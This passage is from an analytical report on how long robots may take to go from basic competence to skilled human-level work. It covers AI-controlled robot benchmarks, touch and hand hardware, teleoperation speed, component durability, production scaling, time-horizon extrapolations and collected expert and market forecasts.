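But the general model can leave fast decisions to a program or a small network, as Figure's Helix does. In Wang and colleagues' test, Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks when the simulation waited for it and 17 when the simulation kept running. Slow reactions therefore reduced Astra's successes by about a quarter, much less than one might expect from a 200-fold gap in speed. Nearly all the agents dealt with the time pressure by writing programs.

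**Tacit skill** looks like a bigger obstacle. Ge and colleagues let a person use the same tools as the AI models, through a screen. The person succeeded in 23 of 25 simulated trials, and the best model in 15. The person also succeeded in 4 of 5 trials at folding clothes with the final version of the tool, while the models succeeded in 3 of 20. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 usually failed because they tried to pinch the tip of a sleeve, where the robot's fingers closed on nothing.

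Binder's claim about competent operators is well supported here, because a person could do the job with those tools. The models were excellent at many kinds of office work but were not yet competent operators. They could recognize a folded shirt but were poor at choosing where to grip one.

The evidence that AI can learn a task from few attempts is encouraging when the task is a computer game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

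Physical tasks seem to need more practice. Wang and colleagues tested Astra on 391 hard simulated tasks with different kinds of help. With only a robot's normal sensors and no resets, it solved 28%. It solved 45% when given the exact position of every object, 53% when allowed unlimited resets of the scene, and 68% with both.

The difference was clearest for steps that required precision, such as fitting parts together. The researchers reran 91 tasks in which Astra had failed at such a step. It solved 19% of them with no extra help, 21% when it knew the exact positions and 36% when it could reset the scene and try again. Practice therefore helped much more than better information, as one would expect if the missing skill is tacit. A real robot can also practice fitting parts together, but it can't undo damage, such as a broken glass, by reloading a saved scene.

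### Trials still take time

ameliakmichael acknowledges that general AI may not help robots much. Coding agents had become very useful without dramatically speeding up robotics, perhaps because robots need real-world data that nobody has collected. Astra weakens that objection, since its successor doubled the success rate on Ember-0 within two months. Unitree's Wang Xingxing now says his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough, according to 数智前线, and that robots might tidy a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027. But the same article expects no change on production lines in the near term, because Astra is too slow and expensive.

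Even a very intelligent model would need physical tests to show that its robot was reliable. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that trustworthy evidence that robot programs work remains hard to get, even as the programs become easy to write. AI can't yet be trusted to judge the results. In one benchmark they cite, the best of 13 AI judges scored only 0.77 at telling successful robot attempts from failures, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

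XDOF can run 480 trials a day on its six workstations. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take XDOF about six days. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about two months. XDOF could shorten the testing by adding workstations, but engineers would have to repeat at least some of the trials whenever they changed the model.

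For short tasks, then, testing is more likely to add weeks or months than decades. Tests of longer jobs are harder to speed up. Levine's household robot is supposed to run a home for six months with little guidance, and a full test takes six months, however intelligent the model is. If the robot forgets where the family keeps its spare keys during the fifth month, its developers will have to wait another five months to see whether their fix worked.

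## Are today's robot hands and bodies good enough?

If a robot with perfect control software still worked worse than a skilled person, the remaining gap would come from its hands, sensors, joints and power supply. Cotra and Lee disagree about how large this hardware gap is. Cotra suspects that humanoids aren't very useful yet mainly because their "brains" are bad, while Lee thinks their hands, balance and durability are also far behind the human body's.

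Nobody has perfect software to test today's robot hands and bodies with. But people who operate robots by remote control, and people who work without normal hands, give a rough idea of whether the hardware is good enough.

### Brooks on touch

The best-known argument that today's robot hands are inadequate comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors that detect stretch and force.

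Brooks illustrates the point with two videos from a lab at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the same task takes her four times as long. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn the next one the right way round.

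Brooks also thinks that developers are collecting the wrong data. Engineers spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures without losing what a listener or viewer needs before speech recognition and image labeling improved enormously by learning from huge collections of recordings. Nobody has done the same for touch. Figure and Tesla had both announced that they would train humanoids on video of people's hands, which leaves out what the hands feel. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

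The match videos show that touch makes a person much faster, but they are weaker evidence that a robot needs it. The woman had learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingertips and then suddenly lost it, but she still lit the match. A robot can learn from the start to rely on its cameras.

Later results count against the stronger version of the argument. Brooks cited Holson's 15 chores as examples of what humanoids must do. Physical Intelligence's robots soon did most of them with only cameras and simple grippers. Holson, whose criticisms of robot training data Brooks had quoted at length, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. But two of the hardest chores were impossible with those grippers, whatever software the robots used.

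A narrower claim about ordinary cameras still holds. Replying to readers, Brooks says the essay is about those cameras and doesn't rule out other sensors. One of his examples is finding the right object by feel in the inside pocket of a bag. A camera on the wrist can't see much in there. Holson agrees that nobody yet knows how robots will do this, and says touch sensors are more expensive and delicate than cameras. A mechanic tightening a bolt behind a pipe also has to work by feel.

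### Hooks and numb fingers

People without normal hands can still do a great deal of manual work. Some amputees use a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes. They farm, weld and work in construction with it, although it gives them almost no sense of touch. People whose fingers are permanently numb learn to guide their hands by eye. Even someone whose fingertips have just gone numb can hold a glass filled to the brim without spilling it.

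One reader pointed Brooks to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that Stenger is a law clerk, and that her dexterity in videos is at a very different level from what factory work or nursing requires. That seems fair. These cases are encouraging for robots with good software because they show that intelligence can make up for a poor hand, though not necessarily for all the lost speed. Hook users can also feel force through their arm and shoulder, which many robots can't.

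Changing the workplace can help too. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable humanoids with "crappy hands" could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. This is an option in a factory, where the owner can change the equipment, but not in jobs like plumbing, where the worker has to deal with whatever is already installed.

### A person at the controls

Teleoperation tests the body more directly, because a person, not software, controls the robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has used NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry, so its body can do those chores.

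A video of a robot succeeding at a task doesn't prove how fast the robot is, how hard it can push or how often it fails. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration may be the one success in 100 attempts, and that editing may make the robot look faster than it is. Most teleoperated demonstrations also involve light household or tabletop work, and hardly any show a humanoid digging or using power tools.

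Timed tests are more informative. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bare hands with a pair of teleoperated robot arms on ten everyday tasks, with 40 attempts at each. In the best setup, the operator moved two 3D-printed copies of the arms, which pushed back when a model predicted that a movement was likely to fail. The table gives average times for five of the tasks.

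| Task | Bare hands | Virtual-reality controls | Best controls | Best controls compared with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping soybeans | 12 s | 70 s | 44 s | 3.7 times as long |
| Taking out and uncapping a pen | 7 s | 52 s | 31 s | 4.4 times |
| Pouring water | 12 s | 104 s | 78 s | 6.5 times |
| Folding a towel | 22 s | 234 s | 157 s | 7.1 times |
| Picking up a spoon | 19 s | 328 s | 174 s | 9.2 times |

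Across all ten tasks, operators took a median of about six times as long with the arms as with bare hands. Yet with the best controls, they succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, almost as many as the 397 with bare hands. The arms could physically do these tasks reliably, but only slowly. The true gap in speed may be wider, because people took 19 seconds to pick up a spoon by hand and so may not have been hurrying.

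Much of the slowness comes from the controls. With virtual reality, the same arms took about 1.7 times as long overall as with the best controls, and failed in 91 of 400 attempts. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people guided a robot arm by hand to record demonstrations. They finished five tasks 1.8 to 4.8 times as fast as with a remote interface, although some of that speed may have come from their own muscles.

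Practice also affects how quickly people work by teleoperation. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moving an eye-surgery instrument took a median of 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by teleoperation on their fourth attempt. The gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds per attempt, so experts would presumably do better. The instrument didn't move detectably faster with practice, and the operators seem to have saved time by making fewer separate movements.

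Hardware still limits speed. *DexWrist* (2025) describes a new robot wrist that made three robots 1.4 to 4.9 times as fast at test tasks they did autonomously. The smallest gain was on the Franka arm, the model PhAIL uses, where the controller stayed the same when the wrist was changed.

In *Introducing PhAIL*, people were four times as fast with their bare hands as when they teleoperated the arm. That gap reflects both the arm's own limits and the awkwardness of controlling it remotely. If better controls saved as much time there as in DexDirect, the arm itself would, roughly estimated, slow the work by a factor of about two at most, so perfect software could bring it to at least half of a person's speed.

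That estimate mixes different robots and tasks, so it could easily be wrong. On simple tasks, robots' bodies may not limit them at all, since Figure's robot sorted packages almost as fast as a person.

### The missing remote workers

If robot bodies were good enough, companies could hire people in low-wage countries to operate them remotely. Plenty of people would take the work, yet hardly any company offers it for ordinary manual jobs. This looks like strong evidence that the bodies aren't good enough, though slow controls could also explain it.

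A $20,000 robot body that lasts for 4,000 working hours costs $5 an hour. At a sixth of human speed, it needs six hours to do one hour of a person's work, so the body costs $30 for each human hour it replaces. Paying an operator $3 an hour adds $18, for a total of $48, which is more than most manual workers cost. If software could drive the same body at full human speed, the body would cost only $5 for each human hour.

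Teleoperation would therefore be rare even if robot bodies, with better control, could keep up with people. Network delays, privacy concerns in homes and the need for someone on site to fix the robot make it even less attractive. Its rarity shows that today's bodies and controls are inadequate together, but it is only weak evidence about the bodies alone.

### Wear, batteries and repair

The 4,000-hour lifespan is an assumption, and there is little good public data on how long humanoids last. Figure's robot at BMW worked for the equivalent of a little over 60% of a full-time year, but we can't tell from that total how many parts Figure had to replace.

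A humanoid has many parts that can wear out. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, according to Epoch AI's report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Reducers are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. If a robot has 30 reducers and each fails once in 10,000 hours on average, one will fail about every 333 hours, or every eight weeks of full-time work. To average a full-time year between failures, each reducer would have to last 60,000 hours.

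More dexterous hands make the problem worse. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered moving units, in each hand. Adding 100 parts with the same failure rate would cut the average time between failures to 77 hours, less than two weeks of work. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most robot hands are still two-finger grippers, a design from the mid-1960s.

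The cost depends on how often the robot needs repair. A $500 repair every 40 hours adds $12.50 to each hour of work, while the same repair once a year adds 25 cents. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out. Such a robot could be a bad purchase even if it matched a skilled worker between repairs.

Batteries are easier to work around. Lee imagines a prototype that runs for an hour or two per charge. If it ran for two hours and charged for two, it could still work 12 hours a day, and swapping batteries would shorten the wait to minutes. A fixed arm in a factory needs no battery. Short running times are a bigger obstacle on a remote farm or halfway up a telephone pole.

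Walking robots pose a danger to people nearby that wheeled robots mostly avoid. A humanoid that starts to fall swings its legs hard to catch itself, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size one while it walks. Doubling a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight, so a small humanoid that seems safe is poor evidence that a large one would be. The danger hardly matters in a fenced-off part of a warehouse, but it rules out having a large humanoid help a frail person to the bathroom. Holson prefers robots with arms and a head on a wheeled base, partly for this reason.

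### Where the hands are needed

How much poor robot hands matter depends on how much work needs hands. A July 2026 analysis of US jobs covered the occupations an economy would need to make robots and computer chips, along with the mines, machines and power plants behind them. More than half of the tasks, weighted by the number of people who do them, would disappear or need only a remote worker. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, and 8% involve reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining 33% require movement and manual dexterity.

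| Kind of manual work | Share of manual work | Share of all tasks | Typical difficulty for a robot's body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | About half | About 17% | Soft or floppy parts |
| Field work | 32% | About 11% | Weather, dirt and changing sites |
| Maintenance and repair | 18% | About 6% | Cramped spaces and work by feel |

Factory work suits robots best because the owner can bring the work to the machine. Industrial arms can lift up to 2,300 kilograms, and specialized machines already do the skilled part of driving screws, splicing wires and wrapping tape. The main exception is the wiring harness, a bundle of cables that has no fixed shape. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness.

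Repair is harder because the robot has to reach the broken part, often in a space designed for a human arm, and may then have to push hard. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, so a robot would need a way to brace or clamp itself. Owners can avoid some of this difficulty by swapping out the whole module and fixing it on a bench.

The analysis includes a guess that even with very capable AI in control, today's machines couldn't do a few percent of the tasks and could do a larger share only awkwardly. This is plausible, but the construction tasks weren't graded one by one.

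The figures also leave out jobs that aren't needed to build robots, such as babysitting, waiting tables and caring for the elderly. A machine that is strong and precise enough for a factory could still be unfit to wash a frail person. The share of all physical work that current robot bodies can't do is therefore probably higher than a few percent.

### One good robot, then millions

A single robot could match a skilled worker years before companies have built enough robots to replace millions of workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt the trend is reliable, since most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

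The tightest limit on production is the supply of reducers. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type each year, and a humanoid needs about six, so current supply could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. Hands as complicated as those of Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

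Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become so useful that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Extrapolating from wartime precedents gives 10 to 30 million. During the Second World War, for example, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But those precedents don't account for the supply of robot parts. The estimates also assume people run the expansion, so robots that helped build factories and other robots could speed it up.

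The lowest of these estimates implies a total of roughly 2 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, compared with billions of people who do physical work. If production then doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total would reach 100 million in 2035 or 2036, about eight years after demand jumped. That is a little faster than the 10 to 20 years Lee expects between a fully capable prototype and robots everywhere.

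Production would delay the automation of some kinds of work much less. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and factories have millions of robots, some of which could do more with better software. Manufacturers shipped humanoids at a rate of more than 44,000 a year in the first half of 2026, which is nearly enough for a small occupation with 50,000 workers if the robots could do the job.

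## How many years do the trends and the forecasters give?

Very few people have forecast how long robots will take to get from GPT-4 level to working as well as skilled people. Most forecasters give a date for only the start or the end of that period. Trends in software and driving allow a rough estimate of its length, but only under several assumptions that nobody has tested on robots.

### From five minutes to a working day

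The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a GPT-4-level robot has a 50% time horizon of five minutes, so it completes about half of the manual tasks that take a skilled person that long. Suppose also that the finishing line is a horizon of eight hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait in years is

(d / 12) × log₂(480 / 5).

The horizon has to grow by a factor of 96, or about 6.6 doublings. The table gives the wait in years for this case and a few others.

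| Starting 50% horizon | Success rate required on eight-hour tasks | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 6.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 8.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 8.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 14.2 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 23.7 |

METR's latest doubling time for software is close to four months, and its average since 2019 is roughly seven. Its estimate for Tesla's driving software is 20 months. Language models took 35 months to get from GPT-4's 3.5-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks, or about five months per doubling.

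The last two rows assume that success rates fall with task length as they do in software. Requiring 80% success then adds about 2.3 doublings, and requiring 99% adds about 7.6, though the 7.6 is an extrapolation.

The doubling time matters more than anything else in the table. Starting from one minute instead of five adds nine months if horizons double every four months, but nearly four years if they double every 20 months.

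Five minutes is a guess, because nobody has published a time horizon for a robot. It may be too high. Even with special training for the chore, Figure's humanoids folded four towels in unfamiliar homes only 62% of the time. A person who takes 22 seconds per towel would finish in about a minute and a half.

METR suggested in July 2025 that even where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years. Going from one minute to one working day in that time would require a doubling time of just under seven months. At Tesla's pace, horizons would double three times in five years, from one minute to eight. METR's evidence came almost entirely from work done on computers, so its suggestion is only a reasonable hope for robots.

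### A doubling time of 54 days

Robot arms controlled directly by general AI models seem to be improving much faster than any column in the table. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could operate a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. Each model had 20 trials per task at each setting, with up to 40 actions per trial. The scores gave credit for partial progress. For example, putting one of three objects in a safe earned 25%, while 100% required putting in all three and closing the lid.

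Among the record-setting models released between July and October 2026, the average score doubled every 53.9 days. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 44 and 61 days.

This doubling time can't go in the table because scores, unlike time horizons, can't exceed 100%. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, so the record can double only once more. Much of the improvement also came from wasting fewer actions. Leet and colleagues found that most models could identify the next step but ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as launching the pen's cap out of reach.

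The models also got faster. The fastest one released in July completed 12.4 steps an hour, and one released 57 days later completed 54.4. A step like putting one object in a safe still takes the newer model more than a minute and costs $4.51. The results are strong evidence that general models are improving very quickly at controlling robot arms, but four months of scores on six tabletop tasks can't show how soon a robot could do a day's work.

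### Long easy jobs and short hard ones

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than about 1.28. It left out a benchmark of questions about videos for this reason. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its success rate would stay above 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, but that length is a poor measure of what the model can do.

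Manual work could easily have the same problem. Figure's robots sorted packages for 200 hours, well past the eight-hour mark, because the last package was no harder than the first. GPT-6 Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials, though a person can do that in a couple of seconds. An average horizon would therefore depend mostly on which tasks the tester picked. METR found that even its software trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

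One of METR's possible experiments is to check whether longer tasks are harder in RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks. Until someone checks this for real manual work, the projection is useful mainly for showing how much its result depends on the doubling time.

The eight-hour threshold is also lenient. A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a robot that spent three days on one day's work would still pass. And language models can already do many self-contained tasks that take a person a working day, but they can't do a programmer's whole job.

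### Founders on the "ChatGPT moment"

Robot companies most often forecast when robots will have their "ChatGPT moment", which is roughly the point at which a robot can do most tasks in unfamiliar places on instruction. That is close to GPT-4 level and far short of skilled work, so these forecasts are about when the period between the two will start.

Unitree's Wang Xingxing has given at least four forecasts in 14 months. In August 2025, when his test was handing someone a bottle of water, he expected the moment in one to five years, according to Liu and Qiao. In April 2026, with a much harder test, he said two to three years, the Hangzhou city government's website reported. That August, he said it would take at least two to three years and might take ten, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

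By October, Unitree's chief had shortened his estimate to a year or two. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports that GPT-6 had changed his mind, and that he thought GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might completely solve the remaining problems. Unitree was already trying GPT-6 on its robots, with results he called very good. He said the robots still needed to become more versatile and efficient before factories could use them on a large scale.

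Wang Xingxing sells humanoids, so he has an interest in predicting fast progress. But he gave his most cautious forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. The bigger problem is that his latest date could slip by years if the next general model helps less than he hopes.

Other Chinese executives at the Boao Forum for Asia in March 2026 gave estimates ranging from two to 10 years for a breakthrough, Liu reports in *Android Breakout Moment Could Take Two to 10 Years*. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of Ace Robotics, thought two years was possible. He expected the breakthrough once robot companies had hundreds of millions of hours of interaction data. They had about 100,000 hours at the time, and he expected them to have 10 million by 2027.

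The 10 million hours look realistic if recordings of people count, since Figure's Index dataset alone was growing by about 18 million hours a year in September. At that pace, Figure would need more than five years to collect 100 million hours. Wang Xiaogang co-founded SenseTime, which is developing new ways to collect such data, so a forecast in which data are the only obstacle suits his business.

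Chen Jianyu, who founded the humanoid maker Robot Era, expected meaningful progress in five to ten years, because robots still don't perform consistently from one place to the next. Shao Hao, chief scientist at the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory, said about ten years. He noted that ten years passed between the rise of deep learning in 2012 and ChatGPT, and that robotics has yet to find a comparably cheap source of data. His comparison assumes that robotics is now where deep learning was in 2012, which seems too pessimistic because robotics can borrow models trained on the web.

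### A robot that runs the house

Forecasts for household robots come closer to predicting when robots will work as well as skilled people. The best known is Levine's. In September 2025, Patel asked him when a machine would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine at first said only that it would probably take single-digit years. Patel kept narrowing the range until Levine agreed that five years was a good median, which means 2030.

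Levine gave five years because he thought the remaining problems need the right combination of known ideas rather than profoundly new ones. He also said that a single-digit number of years was reasonable if researchers were "a bit lucky" and things went to plan. A median shouldn't depend on luck, so five years may be closer to his idea of a good outcome than to his median. He also co-founded a company to build such robots.

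Holson told Scientific American in 2026 that he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He had expected to wait much longer for even a demonstration of a robot doing something useful in a home. He still thinks home robots will take at least six years because products come long after demonstrations, as they did with Waymo's cars. He also said each step towards working in more places seems to take about ten times as much data.

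Some experts expect a longer wait. Brooks predicted in September 2025 that even a profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Shen Dou, an executive vice president at Baidu, told the Boao forum that robots may reach homes last, and that it was uncertain whether they would do so within a decade.

Forecasting websites collect predictions from people who mostly don't sell robots. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The same page gives July 2041 for a robot on sale to the public that can safely change a baby's diaper. The nine-year difference makes sense if safety takes longest, but only 18 people had answered the diaper question, compared with 53 for the household robot.

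On Manifold, people bet play money on whether somebody will develop a reliable household robot before 2030. Their bets implied a 67% chance in January 2025 (Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*) and 49% that December (later Manifold snapshot). Some of the fall is due to the approaching deadline, but if the robot were equally likely to arrive in any remaining month, the chance would have dropped only to about 59%. Traders therefore seem to have become more doubtful, even though robots improved a lot that year.

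Over a slightly later period, forecasts on another question moved the opposite way. Metaculus asks whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 42% chance in October 2025. By July 2026 they gave it 74%, according to *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. A clumsy robot could meet that description, though, and one reason forecasters gave was that many robots already cost less than $20,000.

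Small markets can also be inconsistent with each other. In April 2025, Manifold's *By 2030, Humanoid Robots can Fold laundry* had a 66% chance of humanoids matching a typical clothing store employee for quality and speed. Traders had given almost the same chance to a robot that could do household chores in general, which ought to be much harder. The chores question doesn't require human speed or a humanoid, but those differences probably don't explain why the odds were so close.

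### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree far more than any of these forecasters do, but they are forecasting a far more distant milestone. This is self-sufficient AI, the point at which AI systems and their machines no longer need people. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

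Cotra and Lee disagree much less about how soon AI will be smart enough. According to Cotra, Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary intelligence existed within ten years. Lee expects the delay to come afterwards, from building enough cheap, durable robot bodies. Cotra expects big gains in general intelligence, and expects companies to work on physical and office jobs at the same time.

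Cotra's forecast also includes a route without humanoids, in which very intelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee agrees that a different technology might eventually be necessary but thinks it could take decades to develop. Part of the 40-year difference therefore comes from disagreement about how fast a superintelligent scientist could work, which has little to do with whether robots can do household chores or skilled trades.

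Cotra and Lee also discussed what would change their minds in the next two or three years. Cotra would look at progress in robot hands and general-purpose robot software, and would expect a longer wait if the software stagnated. Lee would predict earlier dates if companies started making humanoids in large numbers, even mediocre ones, and particularly if the robots became cheap and easy to repair. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which fits part of Lee's condition, but most of those robots went into entertainment and research.

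### Which part of the wait do they cover?

The table sorts the main forecasts by milestone.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT moment" | Wang Xingxing, October 2026 | 1–2 years | 2027–2028 |
| | Wang Xingxing, August 2026 | 2–10 years | 2028–2036 |
| | Wang Xiaogang, March 2026 | About 2 years | 2028 |
| | Chen Jianyu, March 2026 | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 |
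| | Shao Hao, March 2026 | About 10 years | 2036 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | Manifold, April 2025 | 66% chance | By 2030 |
| Running or reliably helping in a home | Levine, September 2025 | Median of 5 years | 2030 |
| | Manifold, December 2025 | 49% chance | Before 2030 |
| | Metaculus, October 2025 | Median of about 7 years | August 2032 |
| | Holson, 2026 | At least 6 years | 2032 or later |
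| Safely changing a diaper | Metaculus, October 2025 | About 16 years | July 2041 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra, 2026 | Over 50% chance within 10 years | By 2036 |
| | Lee, 2026 | Median of 50 years | About 2076 |

None of these forecasts gives the time from a GPT-4-level robot to a skilled one. Subtracting Wang Xingxing's date from Levine's would not give a reliable estimate, because they mean different things by their milestones, and someone who expects GPT-4-level robots early probably expects skilled robots early too.

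Levine hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing a job that real customers wanted done, and he estimated five years for the robot housekeeper. That implies a gap of three to four years. It isn't quite the gap between GPT-4-level robots and skilled ones, because his first robot could be much narrower than a GPT-4-level one. For example, a robot that folded boxes all day would count.

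Holson's answer implies at least six years from convincing demonstrations to a home robot that people can buy, including the time to turn a capable machine into a safe product. Lee's 10 to 20 years, from a capable prototype to robots everywhere, would start after the period this report covers.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence can't substitute for forecasts of skilled robots. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the definition covered only the non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs, so an AI could meet it without being able to do physical work.

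Forecasts of employment have a different weakness, because employment depends on how many robots there are as well as on what they can do. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* asks how the number of jobs in one large manual occupation will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. One of its forecasters points out that replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots.

### Forecasts that have come due

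AI has recently improved at software much faster than experts forecast. The same survey asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Models probably reached that level around September 2026, four months after the survey closed. Cotra, whose ten-year forecast is one of the most aggressive in the table, had also expected slower progress in software, and wrote in early 2026 that her forecasts "already feel much too conservative".

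Some forecasts about robots were also too slow. Holson expected robots to need a year to a year and a half to manage his hardest chores, but Physical Intelligence did most of the full set in about three months. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030, but manufacturers were already shipping humanoids at a rate of about 44,000 a year in the first half of 2026.

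Forecasts of robots in everyday use have instead been too optimistic. Lee expected sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere by now. The investor David Friedberg predicted that humanoids would be in mainstream commercial use by the end of 2025, and the website All-In Predictions (2025) judges that they were not. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) found that real-world use grew by just 10% in 2025. Brooks, usually a sceptic, concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his 2018 technology predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic.

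These few memorable forecasts aren't a fair sample, and Brooks judged the accuracy of his own. Still, forecasters seem to have underestimated what robots could be made to do in a demonstration, while expecting people to rely on them too soon. Cotra and Lee may each be correcting for a past mistake, since Cotra expected software to progress more slowly than it did and Lee expected delivery robots too early.

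Three more forecasts reach their deadlines in 2027. Metaculus forecasters expected machines to match kindergartners at building with LEGO by the end of March. According to All-In Predictions, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted in April 2024 that people would be able to get a domestic robot for about $1,000 a month within two or three years, which means by April 2027 at the latest. Levine's estimate of one to two years until a robot does a useful job has a September deadline, but Dyna's towel-folding robots have arguably met it already.
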